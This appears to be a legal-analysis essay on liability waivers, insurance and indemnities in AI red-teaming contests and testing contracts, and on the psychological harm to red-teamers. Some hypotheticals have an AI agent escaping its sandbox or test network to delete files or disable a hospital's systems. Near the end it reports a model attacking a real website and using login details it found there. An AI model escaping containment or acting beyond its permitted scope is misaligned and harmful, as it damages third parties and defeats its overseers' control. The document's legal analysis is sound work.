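The FTC ran its contest under section 3719 of Title 15 of the United States Code, which lets federal agencies offer prizes to encourage innovation. The statute sets a minimum waiver for agencies, whereas private organisers can decide which claims to ask entrants to waive. The version that FindLaw publishes, current as of January 2024, requires registered participants to assume all risks and waive claims against the government for injury, death, damage or loss arising from their participation, even if the government was negligent. The only exceptions are wilful misconduct and claims over the misuse of entrants' intellectual property and confidential information. The waiver therefore appears to cover gross negligence, although state law may limit private waivers more strictly.

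The waiver also protects "related entities", which include contractors, suppliers and cooperating parties. If an AI company lent its model to a federal red-teaming contest, entrants would probably have to waive claims against the company as well as the agency.

Participants must also carry liability insurance or show that they could pay claims themselves, in amounts the agency head sets. The insurance or funds must cover third parties' claims for death, injury, property damage or loss, as well as damage to government property. Any insurance policy must name the government as an additional insured, and participants must agree to indemnify the government against third parties' claims.

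Suppose Ruth entered a federal contest and her AI agent escaped from the test network and disabled a hospital's computers. If the hospital sued the government, the indemnity could leave Ruth responsible for the damages. Insurance might pay some of them, depending on the policy.

An agency can drop the insurance requirement. The indemnity is in the same paragraph of the statute, so the agency can presumably drop that too. The director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy must list each exemption and the reason for it.

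The Federal Trade Commission excused entrants from holding insurance after considering how likely its contest was to cause injury or damage. That was reasonable, since people mostly submitted written proposals. But the agency kept a broad indemnity in its rules, with no stated cap, so entrants without insurance might have had to pay from their own savings if an outsider had sued.

An agency may not make entrants waive claims over its own unauthorised use or disclosure of their intellectual property, trade secrets or confidential business information. A tester with a new attack method might care more about this exception than about the risk of injury, because the method could lose much of its commercial value once others know it.

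On appeal, Frankel argued that the waiver the statute requires covers harm from taking part in a contest, not an agency's breach of its contract with entrants. The government answered that the contract arose from his participation. The statute refers to injury, death and property, which suggests that Congress was thinking mainly about accidents. But Frankel had also accepted the FTC's own, broader release, and the appeal court relied on that release.

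### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024) cite section 3719 as the authority for a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built AI systems to find and fix software flaws, and DARPA planned to award $29.5 million in prizes. Section 3719 required DARPA to obtain the statutory waiver from registered participants.

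The rules refer teams to a separate page for the full terms of the waiver. They do not specify whether DARPA required insurance and an indemnity or excused teams from them, so a team would have needed to read both documents to know what it might owe.

DARPA's scoring probably left less room for a dispute like Frankel's. To win a prize in the semifinal or final, a system had to earn a top-ranking score and outperform publicly available technology. Still, some decisions depended on opinion. Semifinal winners had to submit a technical report that DARPA accepted, and the agency could disqualify participants whose actions it thought violated the "spirit of the competition". It also reserved the right to change the terms without notice.

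Some federal contests rely on laws other than section 3719. DARPA's *Terms and Conditions* cites section 4025 of Title 10 as the authority for the Triage Challenge prizes. An entrant should therefore check which law a contest relies on before assuming that the wilful misconduct exception in section 3719 applies.

### When a judge rejects Ruth's jailbreak

Suppose Ruth enters a private contest that offers $20,000 for the most harmful jailbreak. The rules make the judges' decisions final and release the organiser from all claims. Ruth's prompt gets a model to explain how to make a toxic gas. One judge, a chemist, rejects her entry as not harmful enough because the model's answer leaves out a necessary step.

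State contract law would normally govern the dispute, so *Frankel* would not bind a state court. It might still be persuasive, because the Federal Circuit borrowed its test from a case about a private company's contest.

Ruth would most naturally complain that the chemist was wrong, and she might find two other chemists who consider the missing step trivial. Under the *Frankel* standard this would not be enough, because the organiser promised her a judge's opinion and she received an honest one. Her case would be very different if she found an email in which the chemist called the answer dangerous but agreed to reject it because the sponsor did not want to pay.

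The table applies the same standard to other facts she might prove. Its answers are predictions, and a state court could disagree.

| What Ruth can prove | Would the waiver still protect the organiser? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Another judge gave her entry a high preliminary score | Probably | Frankel had similar evidence and lost |
| The judges set aside a whole class of jailbreaks without scoring them | Probably, if the rules did not promise every entry a score | The Federal Circuit gave judges discretion over their method |
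| The rules promised every entry a score, but the judges honestly overlooked hers | Unclear | This might be an irregularity, but older cases look for bad faith or a lack of honest judgement |
| A clerk typed her score of 9 as 0 | Unclear | A court can easily check the error, but the release may cover human error |
| The chemist rejected her entry without reading it | Probably not | The chemist exercised no honest judgement about it |
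| The chemist secretly had a financial stake in the winning team | Probably not | This is strong evidence of bad faith, and section 3719 prohibits such conflicts in federal contests |
| The organiser never intended to pay anyone | No | This is fraud |

The organiser holds most of the evidence that would help Ruth. Frankel could question the judges only because the trial court had let his contract claim proceed. If Ruth has only a one-line rejection, she may struggle to allege anything specific enough for her claim to proceed. It would help to keep a copy of the rules as they stood when she entered and to ask for the judges' reasons in writing.

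Even if Ruth defeated the waiver, she might not receive the $20,000. The Department of Justice argued that Frankel could not claim the prize as damages, because the FTC had promised only to consider his entry. Wheeler did not need to decide the point. If a court accepted that argument in Ruth's case, she would probably have to show that an honest panel would have put her first. That might be easy if a clerk had mistyped the top score, but much harder if the chemist had never read her entry and hundreds of others were competing.

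## Why do waivers except fraud, gross negligence and intentional misconduct?

Suppose an organiser sends Ruth a kit for testing an AI agent at home. The agent should stay inside a sandbox, a sealed-off part of her computer, while she tries to make it misbehave. If the sandbox fails, the agent could delete her files. An outside check of the sandbox would cost the organiser $20,000. If Ruth has waived every possible claim, the organiser can skip the check and leave her to bear any loss.

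The main argument for the exceptions is that people who know in advance that they will never have to pay damages for their worst conduct have less reason to avoid it. Organisers also care about their reputation, but testers can rarely see how an organiser builds its tools or stores bank details, so they can't easily pick careful organisers.

The argument is weaker for ordinary negligence. Even careful people make mistakes, and Ruth may be happy to accept that risk for a chance at a large prize. But few people would knowingly agree to let an organiser cheat them or harm them on purpose, and an organiser can avoid doing either with little effort.

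Judges also see a public interest in holding people responsible for wilful harm. Unlike a contract, which binds only the people who made it, tort law (the law of civil wrongs) gives everyone a duty not to injure others. Liu (2025), writing for the Supreme Court of California in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc*, argued that contracts reducing responsibility for wilful harm would let people put a price on breaking this duty. California bars insurers from covering wilful wrongs for much the same reason.

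### Exceptions that the contract leaves out

An organiser often gives up very little by writing these exceptions into its terms, because a court would probably impose them anyway, as the appeal court did in *Frankel*. New York's highest court held in 1983 that a party cannot escape liability for wilful or grossly negligent acts, "no matter how flat and unqualified" the terms of the agreement (quoted in Konon's 1994 commentary, *Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp*, in the *Pace Law Review*).

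Gray Swan's release from "any type of damages" contains no exceptions. Under California or New York law, it would probably defeat a claim by Ruth over an honest mistake, but not a claim that the company had cheated her.

The contest terms do not specify a governing law, though, and the states do not all agree. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the California Supreme Court reviewed decisions from across the country and found that the vast majority refused to let a release cover gross negligence. A handful allowed it, mostly in cases about motor racing. One came from Pennsylvania, whose law governs Gray Swan's general terms. In 1985 a court there let a racetrack's release for "negligence" cover gross negligence as well. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has since joined the majority, refusing to enforce a release of recklessness in *Tayar v. Camelback Ski Corp.* (2012) and a release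 of gross negligence in *Feleccia v. Lackawanna College* (2019).

A blanket clause can do harm even where a court would not enforce it in full. Ruth may read it, conclude that she has no case and never ask a lawyer. The California Supreme Court explained that a waiver is a defence, so if she does sue, the organiser must raise it and establish that it is valid for her claim.

### California's list: fraud, wilful injury and violation of law

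Section 1668 of California's Civil Code has not changed since 1872. Contracts are "against the policy of the law" if their object, directly or indirectly, is to exempt someone from responsibility for:

- their own fraud;
- "willful injury to the person or property of another";
- violation of law, "whether willful or negligent".

To prove fraud in California, Ruth would generally have to show that the organiser told her something false, or hid something it had a duty to reveal, and that it knew the truth and meant her to rely on the falsehood. She would also have to show that she reasonably relied on it and lost something by doing so. Liu describes a 1966 case in which a company sold tomato seed as early-maturing, although it knew that some of the plants would mature late. The buyers lost half a field. The warranty limited damages to the price of the seed, but the court refused to apply that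 limit because the company had knowingly misdescribed the seed.

Whatever the setting, courts won't enforce a waiver of liability for wilful injury, which is harm that someone causes on purpose. In a 1976 case, a doctor alleged that a hospital had conspired to destroy her practice by revoking her staff privileges. The hospital argued that a release in its bylaws protected it. The Supreme Court of California held the release invalid for intentional wrongdoing, without considering how important the hospital's services were or how much bargaining power the doctor had.

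The statute does not mention gross negligence. The court had to decide in 2007 whether a waiver could cover it.

### Gross negligence: the Adventure Camp case

In 2002, Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy and cerebral palsy, went to a summer camp that the City of Santa Barbara ran for children with developmental disabilities. Her mother signed the application form, which included, in very small type, a release of liability for "any negligent act". She also told the city that Katie was prone to seizures, often in water, and needed supervision while swimming. The city assigned a college student to watch her.

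On the second swimming day, Katie had a mild seizure while waiting to enter the locker room. The student sent another counsellor to report it, but the supervisor said the report never arrived. The student watched Katie for about 45 minutes, heard nothing and decided it was safe for her to swim. As many as 300 other children were in the pool area. After Katie's second dive, the student looked away for no more than 15 seconds and lost sight of her. Lifeguards later pulled Katie from the bottom of the pool, and she died the next day.

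Her parents sued, and the city relied on the release. A lower court had held that the release was valid for ordinary negligence, and the Supreme Court left that ruling in place. It considered only gross negligence, meaning no care at all or an extreme departure from ordinary care. California's jury instruction uses the same definition.

Six of the seven judges refused to let the release cover gross negligence. The four in the majority reasoned that an agreement should not remove the obligation to meet "even a minimal standard of care". Their rule depends on how bad the conduct was, not on the kind of activity, so it should apply to AI contests as well as summer camps. Liu later described the rule as categorical. The judges gave the parents the chance to prove that someone at the camp had been grossly negligent, but did not decide that question themselves.

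Justice Baxter dissented. He thought that cities might cut back programmes like the camp if they could not rely on broad releases, and that the legislature was better placed to weigh this risk, including whether insurance would remain affordable. Several businesses had predicted more drastic effects, with health club associations warning that commercial clubs could become "a thing of the past".

The majority compared these predictions with what had happened in states with stricter rules. New York has long barred gyms from enforcing waivers even of ordinary negligence, yet Bally Total Fitness, one of the companies predicting disaster, ran 36 clubs there. Virginia enforces no advance releases of personal injury claims. The court's librarians looked for recreational programmes for disabled children and found about one for every 16,500 children with a mental disability in Virginia, compared with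 one for every 18,000 in California. The court did not treat this rough count as decisive, but the city conceded that it had found no empirical evidence for its position. An AI company that argued it would have to close its bounty if it couldn't waive liability for gross negligence would face the same request for evidence.

Justice Kennard agreed with the result but made a good objection to the reasoning. In 1872 the legislature expressly barred railways and other common carriers from waiving liability for gross negligence, but it left the term out of section 1668. She inferred that the omission was deliberate, and would have judged each release in its context. The majority replied that the court had already gone beyond the statute's wording in *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), when it refused to enforce a hospital's waiver of liability for ordinary negligence.

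*Tunkl* still governs most waivers of ordinary negligence in California. The court listed six factors, including whether the service is a practical necessity, whether the provider has much more bargaining power, and whether the customer comes under the provider's control. Courts have since struck down waivers used by landlords, banks and childcare providers, and upheld those used by gyms, ski resorts and bicycle races. An AI contest seems closer to a bicycle race than to a hospital, because Ruth can choose not to enter. She would have a better argument against the waiver if she earned her living through a single platform that required it.

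The table applies California's categories to Ruth's test kit.

| Conduct | Test | Example | Could a waiver cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Failure to take reasonable care | An engineer tests the sandbox but overlooks a flaw | Probably, in a voluntary contest |
| Gross negligence | Not even scant care, or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct | Nobody runs the kit even once before sending it out | No |
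| Recklessness | Deliberately doing something so dangerous that harm is highly probable, without necessarily wanting it | Managers know that the agent deletes files on most computers, but send the kit out to meet a deadline | No |
| Wilful injury | Harming someone on purpose | An engineer programs the agent to delete a critic's files | No |
| Fraud | Knowingly deceiving someone into relying on a falsehood, at a cost to them | The organiser tells testers that an auditor approved the sandbox when no audit took place | No |

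### Caps on damages, and promises broken on purpose

An organiser might try to avoid section 1668 by limiting its liability instead of removing it entirely. New England Country Foods had sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's since 1999, and later hired VanLaw to manufacture it. Their contract excluded claims for lost profits and capped other damages. New England sought $6 million, alleging that VanLaw secretly promised to copy the sauce and sell it directly to Trader Joe's, which then ended its relationship with New England. A federal court dismissed the case because the contract limited damages without removing all liability.

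In April 2025 the Supreme Court of California held that section 1668 also invalidates limits on damages for wilful injury. Justice Liu wrote that the legislature did not intend to let parties "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". The rule applied even though both parties were businesses that had agreed to the terms. Under this rule, an organiser that deliberately deleted a participant's files could not use a $100 cap to limit the damages it owed her.

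The ruling does not settle whether a cap can limit damages for gross negligence. In 1987 a California court applied a $250 limit in a burglar alarm contract even though the claimant wanted to allege gross negligence. The judges in the Adventure Camp case declined to say whether that decision was right. If Liu is right that caps and full releases generally fail in the same circumstances, a court would probably now refuse to apply such a cap. Until one does, testers get some extra certainty from the written exception for gross negligence in huntr's terms, which specify California law.

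Section 1668 does not apply to a pure breach of contract, even a deliberate one. Suppose an organiser owes Ruth a $20,000 prize and refuses to pay because it would rather keep the money. Courts generally ignore a party's motives for breaking a contract, so a clause limiting what she can recover might be enforceable, unless it was so one-sided as to be unconscionable. But if the organiser did not intend to pay anyone when it offered the prize, Ruth may have a claim for fraud, which the clause could not limit.

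Ruth could not solve this problem just by calling the broken promise a fraud. In a 2012 case that Liu discusses, a company lost its fraud claim because it had not shown any wrongdoing independent of the breach of contract. A written exception for "intentional misconduct" might help her more, because a court could read that to include a deliberate refusal to pay.

### Waiving a safety law

A week after the barbecue sauce ruling, the same court considered section 1668's reference to "violation of law". In March 2017 Ty Whitehead suffered a traumatic brain injury when his bicycle hit a large pothole in Oakland during a training ride for a charity event. That morning he had signed a release that covered negligence by the owners of the course and listed "broken pavement" among the risks. The lower courts enforced it, reasoning that a recreational ride did not affect the public interest under *Tunkl*.

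*Whitehead v. City of Oakland* (Evans, 2025) held that the lower courts had applied the wrong test. Whitehead alleged that the city had breached a statutory duty to keep its roads safe. Section 1668 expressly covers negligent violations of law, so the release could not shield the city from liability for breaching a duty that protects public safety, even through ordinary negligence. Whitehead still had to prove his claim.

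This may give testers a way around a waiver without proving gross negligence, but Evans left open whether the rule covers every breach of a statute. A concurring opinion pointed out that another section of the Civil Code lets people waive a law that exists solely for their own benefit, but not one established for a public reason.

Courts have not tested whether AI safety statutes create duties like the one in *Whitehead*. A law requiring companies to contain their agents during tests would be a strong candidate, because it would protect the public from physical or financial harm. Duties to publish a safety plan or report an incident, such as those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, are weaker candidates. Ruth would struggle to show that a missing report caused the loss of her files, and the statute might not let individuals sue over a missing report.

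Data security laws may be more useful to Ruth. Section 1798.81.5 of California's Civil Code requires businesses to protect certain personal information about the state's residents with reasonable security measures, and section 1798.84 voids any waiver of that protection. If an organiser left Ruth's bank details on an open server, she could argue that these sections override its release. She would still need to show that the sections covered her and the leaked details.

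### New York: reckless indifference

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, also refuses to enforce waivers of liability for gross negligence, but it defines gross negligence more narrowly. The conduct must show "reckless indifference to the rights of others" or come close to intentional wrongdoing.

Many of the leading cases involve alarm companies, whose work resembles security testing. A client hires a specialist to help protect it from intruders or other dangers. The specialist misses something, the client loses far more than it paid for the service, and the contract limits the specialist's liability to a token sum. But a tester who attacks a system can cause damage directly, while an alarm company usually just fails to prevent it.

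*Sommer v. Federal Signal Corp* (Kaye, 1992) concerned a fire in a 42-storey Manhattan building. Holmes Protection monitored the building's alarms and relayed them to the fire department. It had switched off the service one Saturday during building work and restored it that night. On Monday morning the building's chief engineer, unaware that the service was back on, phoned to ask Holmes to reactivate it. The dispatcher, allegedly an untrained substitute, misunderstood and thought the engineer wanted the service off. When fire signals began to arrive less than ten minutes later, he ignored them. The owner claimed more than $7 million in damages. The contract released Holmes from liability for negligence and, as a fallback, limited damages to $250 or a tenth of the annual charge, whichever was less.

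The trial judge called the episode a "misadventure" and dismissed the owner's claims. But according to Konon, the Court of Appeals held that a jury should decide whether the dispatcher had made a simple mistake or shown reckless indifference.

The same day, the New York Court of Appeals ruled for an alarm company in *David Gutter Furs v. Jewelers Protection Services, Ltd* (1992). Thieves had stolen furs worth about $300,000, and the alarm had not sounded. The fur dealer's expert listed several faults in the design, including too few motion detectors, no shock sensor and no inspection after the dealer moved in. The judges held that even together these faults did not suggest reckless indifference, so the waiver protected the company.

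The New York Court of Appeals decided a more extreme case the following year, *Colnaghi, USA, Ltd. v. Jewelers Prot. Servs., Ltd* (1993). The same alarm company had left an art gallery's skylight unprotected, and burglars entered through it and stole 20 paintings. The gallery's expert called the system "far below professional standards". The court still dismissed the gallery's claims, explaining that gross negligence in this context differs from ordinary negligence "in kind, not only degree".

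California's test for gross negligence is largely a matter of degree, so a very bad mistake can be enough. In New York, the claimant normally needs evidence that the company knew of a danger, or had strong reason to suspect one, and did not care. A testing firm that overlooked a well-known type of jailbreak might therefore lose its waiver's protection in California but keep it in New York.

In New York, falling below professional standards can still count towards gross negligence alongside other evidence. In a 2019 dispute over an underpriced bid to build a toll road, summarised by the New York Appellate Digest, the signs of gross negligence included departures from industry standards, failure to follow the company's own review policy and the dismissal of key people overseeing the bid. The exception for gross negligence also applies outside commercial contracts. In *Dillon v Motorcycle Safety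 School, Inc* (2009), the New York Appellate Division, First Department, let a claim against a motorcycle school continue because there were unresolved facts about whether the school had been grossly negligent.

### An insurance clause can succeed where a waiver fails

Burglars broke into a branch of Abacus Federal Savings Bank in Manhattan one Saturday in March 2004. They spent several hours cutting into the vault with torches and took about $590,000 in cash, as well as property worth more than $926,000 from customers' safe deposit boxes. Nobody called the police until an employee arrived on Monday morning. The bank had hired ADT to provide its main alarm and Diebold a backup. Both contracts released the companies from liability for negligence and capped damages at $250.

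The bank alleged that both companies had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning, but had neither investigated the faults nor warned anyone at the branch. Its expert counted 17 telephone line failures in the three months before the burglary. Ciparick (2012), in *Abacus Fed. Sav. Bank v ADT Sec. Servs., Inc*, held that these allegations, if true, went well beyond poor design and amounted to gross negligence, because the companies had known of the problem and said nothing.

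The bank could nevertheless sue only ADT. In its contract with Diebold, it had promised to insure itself against theft, to "look solely to its insurer" for any loss and to waive claims against Diebold. The contract also waived subrogation, the right an insurer normally has to sue whoever caused a loss it has paid for. The court treated these terms as a way to allocate insurance, not as an attempt to escape responsibility, so it barred the bank's whole claim against Diebold, including the allegation of gross negligence. ADT's contract left insurance to the bank's discretion and contained no such waiver, so the bank could sue ADT for breach of contract over its own losses, though not its customers'.

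This distinction makes sense for the victim, who should receive the insurance money. It does little for deterrence, because Diebold escaped liability for conduct that the gross negligence rule is meant to discourage. A tester who agreed to a similar clause but never bought the insurance could receive no compensation. A red-teaming firm should therefore check the insurance section of a contract as carefully as the waiver.

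### Germany, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Under section 276(3) of the German Civil Code, even a negotiated contract cannot release a party in advance from liability for its intentional wrongdoing. Under section 309 no. 7, standard terms also cannot exclude or limit a business's liability for gross negligence, or for death or injury caused by any negligence. Section 309 directly protects consumers, but German courts usually apply similar limits to standard terms between businesses.

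German courts also tend to strike out an excessive standard term instead of cutting it back to what the law allows. A release from "any type of damages" might then give an organiser no protection, even for ordinary negligence. In the Adventure Camp case, by contrast, the city's release failed only for gross negligence. Organisers therefore have a stronger reason to state the exceptions if German law applies.

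The UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 treats ordinary and gross negligence alike. Under section 2, a business cannot exclude or restrict liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. For other losses, such as deleted files, it can do so only if the term is reasonable. If a clause caps damages at a fixed sum, the court must consider the business's resources and whether it could have bought insurance, under section 11. A large AI company might therefore have trouble defending a $100 cap. English courts also refuse to let people exclude liability for their own fraud. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now governs consumer contracts and has its own fairness test.

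The EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 covers terms that a business did not negotiate individually with a consumer. Such a term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for a consumer's death or injury. The directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so a student who enters a jailbreak contest for fun may qualify, but Ruth, who does this work for a living, probably would not.

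### One accident under two laws

Suppose Ruth has released the organiser from "any type of damages", and her test kit arrives without a working sandbox. The agent deletes two months of her work for a client, and she spends $12,000 redoing it. Nobody at the organiser knew about the fault because nobody there had run the kit. An expert testifies that any competent developer would have tried it at least once.

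In California she would have a good chance of defeating the waiver. Sending strangers an AI agent without running it even once could easily count as an extreme departure from ordinary care. A judge would probably let a jury decide, and if the jury agreed with her, she could recover the $12,000.

She would probably lose in New York. The organiser left an obvious weak point unprotected, as the alarm company did with the gallery's skylight, and that was not enough to show gross negligence. Without evidence that the organiser knew of the danger and disregarded it, a court could dismiss her claim before trial.

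Ruth's case would look much more like the bank's claim against ADT if three other testers had emailed the organiser that the agent had deleted their files, and the organiser had kept sending out kits for three weeks without warning anyone. The waiver would then probably fail in New York as well, and those emails would help her there far more than the expert's opinion of the sandbox.

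## What risks do contracted red-teamers take on, and who answers for them?

The company picks and pays each contracted red-teamer, and often lets them see the model months before release. Public contest entrants all accept the same terms, and most earn nothing. A contracted testing firm with its own lawyers may be able to negotiate who bears which losses, but an individual like Ruth will probably sign whatever the company sends her.

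Before it launched GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers from 29 countries, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had access for several months to versions from different stages of training. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI also named three specialist organisations that had worked with it: METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for scheming and deception; and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular.

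Ahmad and colleagues explain that a company might give testers an unfinished model without safety measures so they can see how dangerous it could be while there is still time to add protections. The findings may be out of date by launch, however. A tester with early access may also discover a jailbreak that criminals could use, or gain a head start in their own research or business. Both risks give the company a reason to demand secrecy, and a tester who accidentally leaks something could face a claim for breach of contract.

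### What is known about the contracts

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies and evaluators usually negotiate each contract separately and keep it strictly confidential, and that they sometimes don't disclose who did the testing. Its co-authors include staff from METR and Apollo Research, so this description probably reflects first-hand experience.

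The best public evidence is OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), which reprints parts of its agreements for testing before release. Testers may use their own work for non-commercial research but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. METR and Apollo Research have both published reports on OpenAI's models after OpenAI reviewed them for accuracy and confidentiality. Testers must also keep confidential anything an unreleased model produces and the terms of the agreement itself. A tester who had accepted a harsh indemnity could therefore breach the contract by warning other testers about it.

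One excerpt is more relaxed, lifting most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and letting researchers publish results from versions OpenAI has made generally available.

None of the excerpts deals with liability. The full contracts probably do, since commercial service agreements usually include a limitation of liability and an indemnity, but outsiders can't tell which side these clauses favour.

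| Term | What OpenAI has disclosed | What remains a matter of inference |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | It offers every outside assessor money or free use of its models; some decline, and payment never depends on the results | Rates, and whether a tester who stops because of distress still gets paid |
| Publication | Testers need written approval | How often OpenAI refuses or asks for changes |
| Confidentiality | Covers unreleased models' output, the tester's results and the contract's own terms | Whether a tester may describe the output to a therapist |
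| Liability and indemnity | Nothing | Probably in the full contracts |
| Employment status | The excerpts call the tester a "Supplier" who performs "Services" | Probably an independent contractor, though a court would look at how the work was really done |

These excerpts come from agreements with assessors, many of them organisations, so an individual red-teamer may sign something different. OpenAI is no more open about the people who produce its training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero on labour practices because it disclosed nothing about these workers' pay, location or protections.

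### How the work can harm testers

Suppose a company hires Ruth for eight weeks to find out whether an unreleased model will encourage suicide or help a racist plan an attack. She spends her days writing prompts in the voice of a violent extremist and grading the model's replies.

Red-teamers have to help make harmful material, whereas content moderators review material that other people have made. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this interactional labour and argues that it carries its own psychological risks. The paper compares red-teaming with the work of actors, therapists, war photographers and content moderators, using existing research on each rather than new data from red-teamers. It also cites an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. They showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real,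 and even when she communicated only by text.

Much of the direct evidence comes from *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people working with harmful content and interviewed 22. Participants described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts, constant wariness and moral injury, which is distress at having acted against one's own values. People could feel worse about themselves as they got better at making a model misbehave. One red-teamer had immersed themselves in white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language.

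It is hard to tell from this study how common such harm is, because only nine survey participants did red-teaming, and five of them also did other content work. Across the whole survey, participants on average rarely had nightmares or intrusive thoughts, and their sleep was fair to good. Red-teamers typically worked with harmful content for 15 hours a week, while most of the sample did so for 30 to 40. Pendse and colleagues also acknowledge that red-teamers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks.

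Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, who face prejudice from people who favour universities in Seoul. Each participant spent about 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. Participants' distress and negative mood were sharply higher after the session than before it, and they thought less well of their own group. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support.

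However, the participants' individual self-esteem held steady, and 14 of them wanted more time for the task. Kim and colleagues had no comparison group, and they took their second measurements straight after the session, so the results don't show how long the distress lasted. The results still support Ahmad and colleagues' concern that red-teaming may be especially hard on members of marginalised groups, whom companies often recruit because they recognise subtle prejudice.

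Workplace support varies a lot. All of Zhang and colleagues' survey participants had access to professional help, though only five of the nine red-teamers used it. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, heard from 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China that most companies there offered no formal psychological support. One outsourced tester said, "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". At another company, men who disliked testing for pornographic output left or moved to other work, and managers gradually gave the job to women.

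*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that volunteers get only the help an organiser chooses to provide. Automation may not spare people from disturbing material, because somebody still has to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used an AI model to attack other models, but its researchers still had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the output.

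### What might help

Many of Pendse and colleagues' recommendations come from the other professions they studied. Actors use routines to step out of a role, and red-teamers could similarly keep a separate computer profile for attacks and talk through each session afterwards. Managers could vary people's assignments and pay experienced red-teamers to support newer ones. Counsellors should be independent of the company, so that testers needn't worry about what their employer will hear. An association like the American actors' union could negotiate recovery time and health insurance for people who move between short contracts.

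These ideas are sensible, but Pendse and colleagues have not tested them on red-teamers. In one study they discuss, talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress among content moderators, while using mental health services was not, which suggests that a company should do more than give people a counsellor's phone number.

Confidentiality agreements make support harder to arrange. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may not cover a tester's emotions, so Ruth could probably tell a friend at another company that she has nightmares. But under a clause like OpenAI's, she might breach the contract by telling a therapist what the unreleased model wrote. A company could fix this with one sentence that permits confidential disclosure to health professionals.

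### What Ruth could claim

Ruth finishes the eight weeks with severe insomnia. She pays $4,000 for therapy and turns down $15,000 of other work. Her options depend heavily on whether the law treats her as an employee.

American employers normally carry workers' compensation insurance, which pays for treatment and part of an injured employee's lost wages. The employee doesn't have to prove that the employer was careless, but usually gives up the right to sue for negligence. Section 5000 of California's Labor Code prevents a waiver from removing this protection.

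It is harder to claim compensation for psychological injuries than for physical ones. California requires proof that work was the predominant cause and, in most cases, at least six months of employment. Ruth worked for eight weeks, so she would probably receive nothing unless a sudden and extraordinary event caused her condition. The company might still argue that the compensation system bars her from suing. Florida generally excludes psychological injuries that don't accompany a physical one.

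If Ruth is an independent contractor, she has no workers' compensation through the company, but she can sue it for negligence. The label in her contract doesn't determine her status. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company can show, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A company that builds AI models could have difficulty showing that about testing them, though the law exempts some professionals and some business-to-business dealings.

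Third, a testing firm might employ Ruth and send her to work on the AI company's model. She might then claim compensation from the firm and also sue the AI company. Many of Facebook's content moderators worked for outside contractors in this way. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims that the work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. The settlement left open whether the moderators would have won in court.

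The waiver matters most when Ruth sues as an outsider. In California, a valid waiver would probably block a claim for ordinary negligence. She could argue that a release covering "any loss connected with the services" didn't tell her she was accepting a risk of psychological injury. She could also argue that the company directed her work and that she needed the income. Both points are relevant under *Tunkl* and make her case stronger than a contest entrant's. In the United Kingdom, personal injury under the Unfair Contract Terms Act includes damage to a person's mental condition, so the Act's ban on waiving liability for negligent injury would probably protect her.

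Even without a waiver, Ruth would have to prove that the company's carelessness caused her illness. Courts tend to be cautious about claims for purely psychological harm, and the company would probably ask about other stress in her life.

### When failure to warn becomes gross negligence

Companies have good reason to know about the risk, because OpenAI's researchers warned of it in 2024. A company could reasonably argue that people who agree to red-team a chatbot expect to see unpleasant content, but it is less reasonable to assume they expect its effects. Several of Zhang and colleagues' participants had expected an ordinary job and found it much harder. They wanted warnings about the content, the tasks and the possible effects.

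Confidentiality strengthens the case for a warning. If former testers can't speak freely, the company may be the only one that knows how many of them became ill.

Kim and colleagues' study shows some of the precautions a careful organiser can take. The team disclosed the risk in the recruitment notice, screened applicants for symptoms of trauma and turned away seven who showed warning signs. Participants gave their consent twice and could stop at any time with full pay. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress, and afterwards participants had a break, a debriefing and details of free counselling. A company would hardly be negligent for omitting the study's breathing exercise, but it would have much more to explain if it took none of these precautions.

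How a court would treat Ruth's claim might depend on facts like these:

- The company has a good information sheet, but a recruiter forgets to send it to her. This is probably ordinary negligence, which a valid waiver would cover.
- The company gives her eight weeks of graphic material with no warning, no support and no way to change tasks. A California jury could find this an extreme departure from ordinary care.
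- Managers know that four earlier testers needed treatment, and decide not to mention it because recruitment is going slowly. This could amount to reckless indifference, so the waiver might fail in New York too.
- A manager tells her the material is mild, knowing that it isn't. She may have a claim for fraud.

There is no known ruling on a red-teamer's claim of this kind, so these are predictions. Ruth would also have to show that a warning would have made a difference, perhaps by leading her to refuse the job or stop earlier.

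### Should auditors answer for careless work?

Testers can also harm third parties. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that one of its models had broken into a real website during a hacking exercise run by Irregular. The firm had meant to isolate the exercise from the internet but misconfigured it. The fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and the model attacked the real site and used login details it found there. OpenAI didn't say who would compensate the site's owner, or how its contract with Irregular divides such losses.

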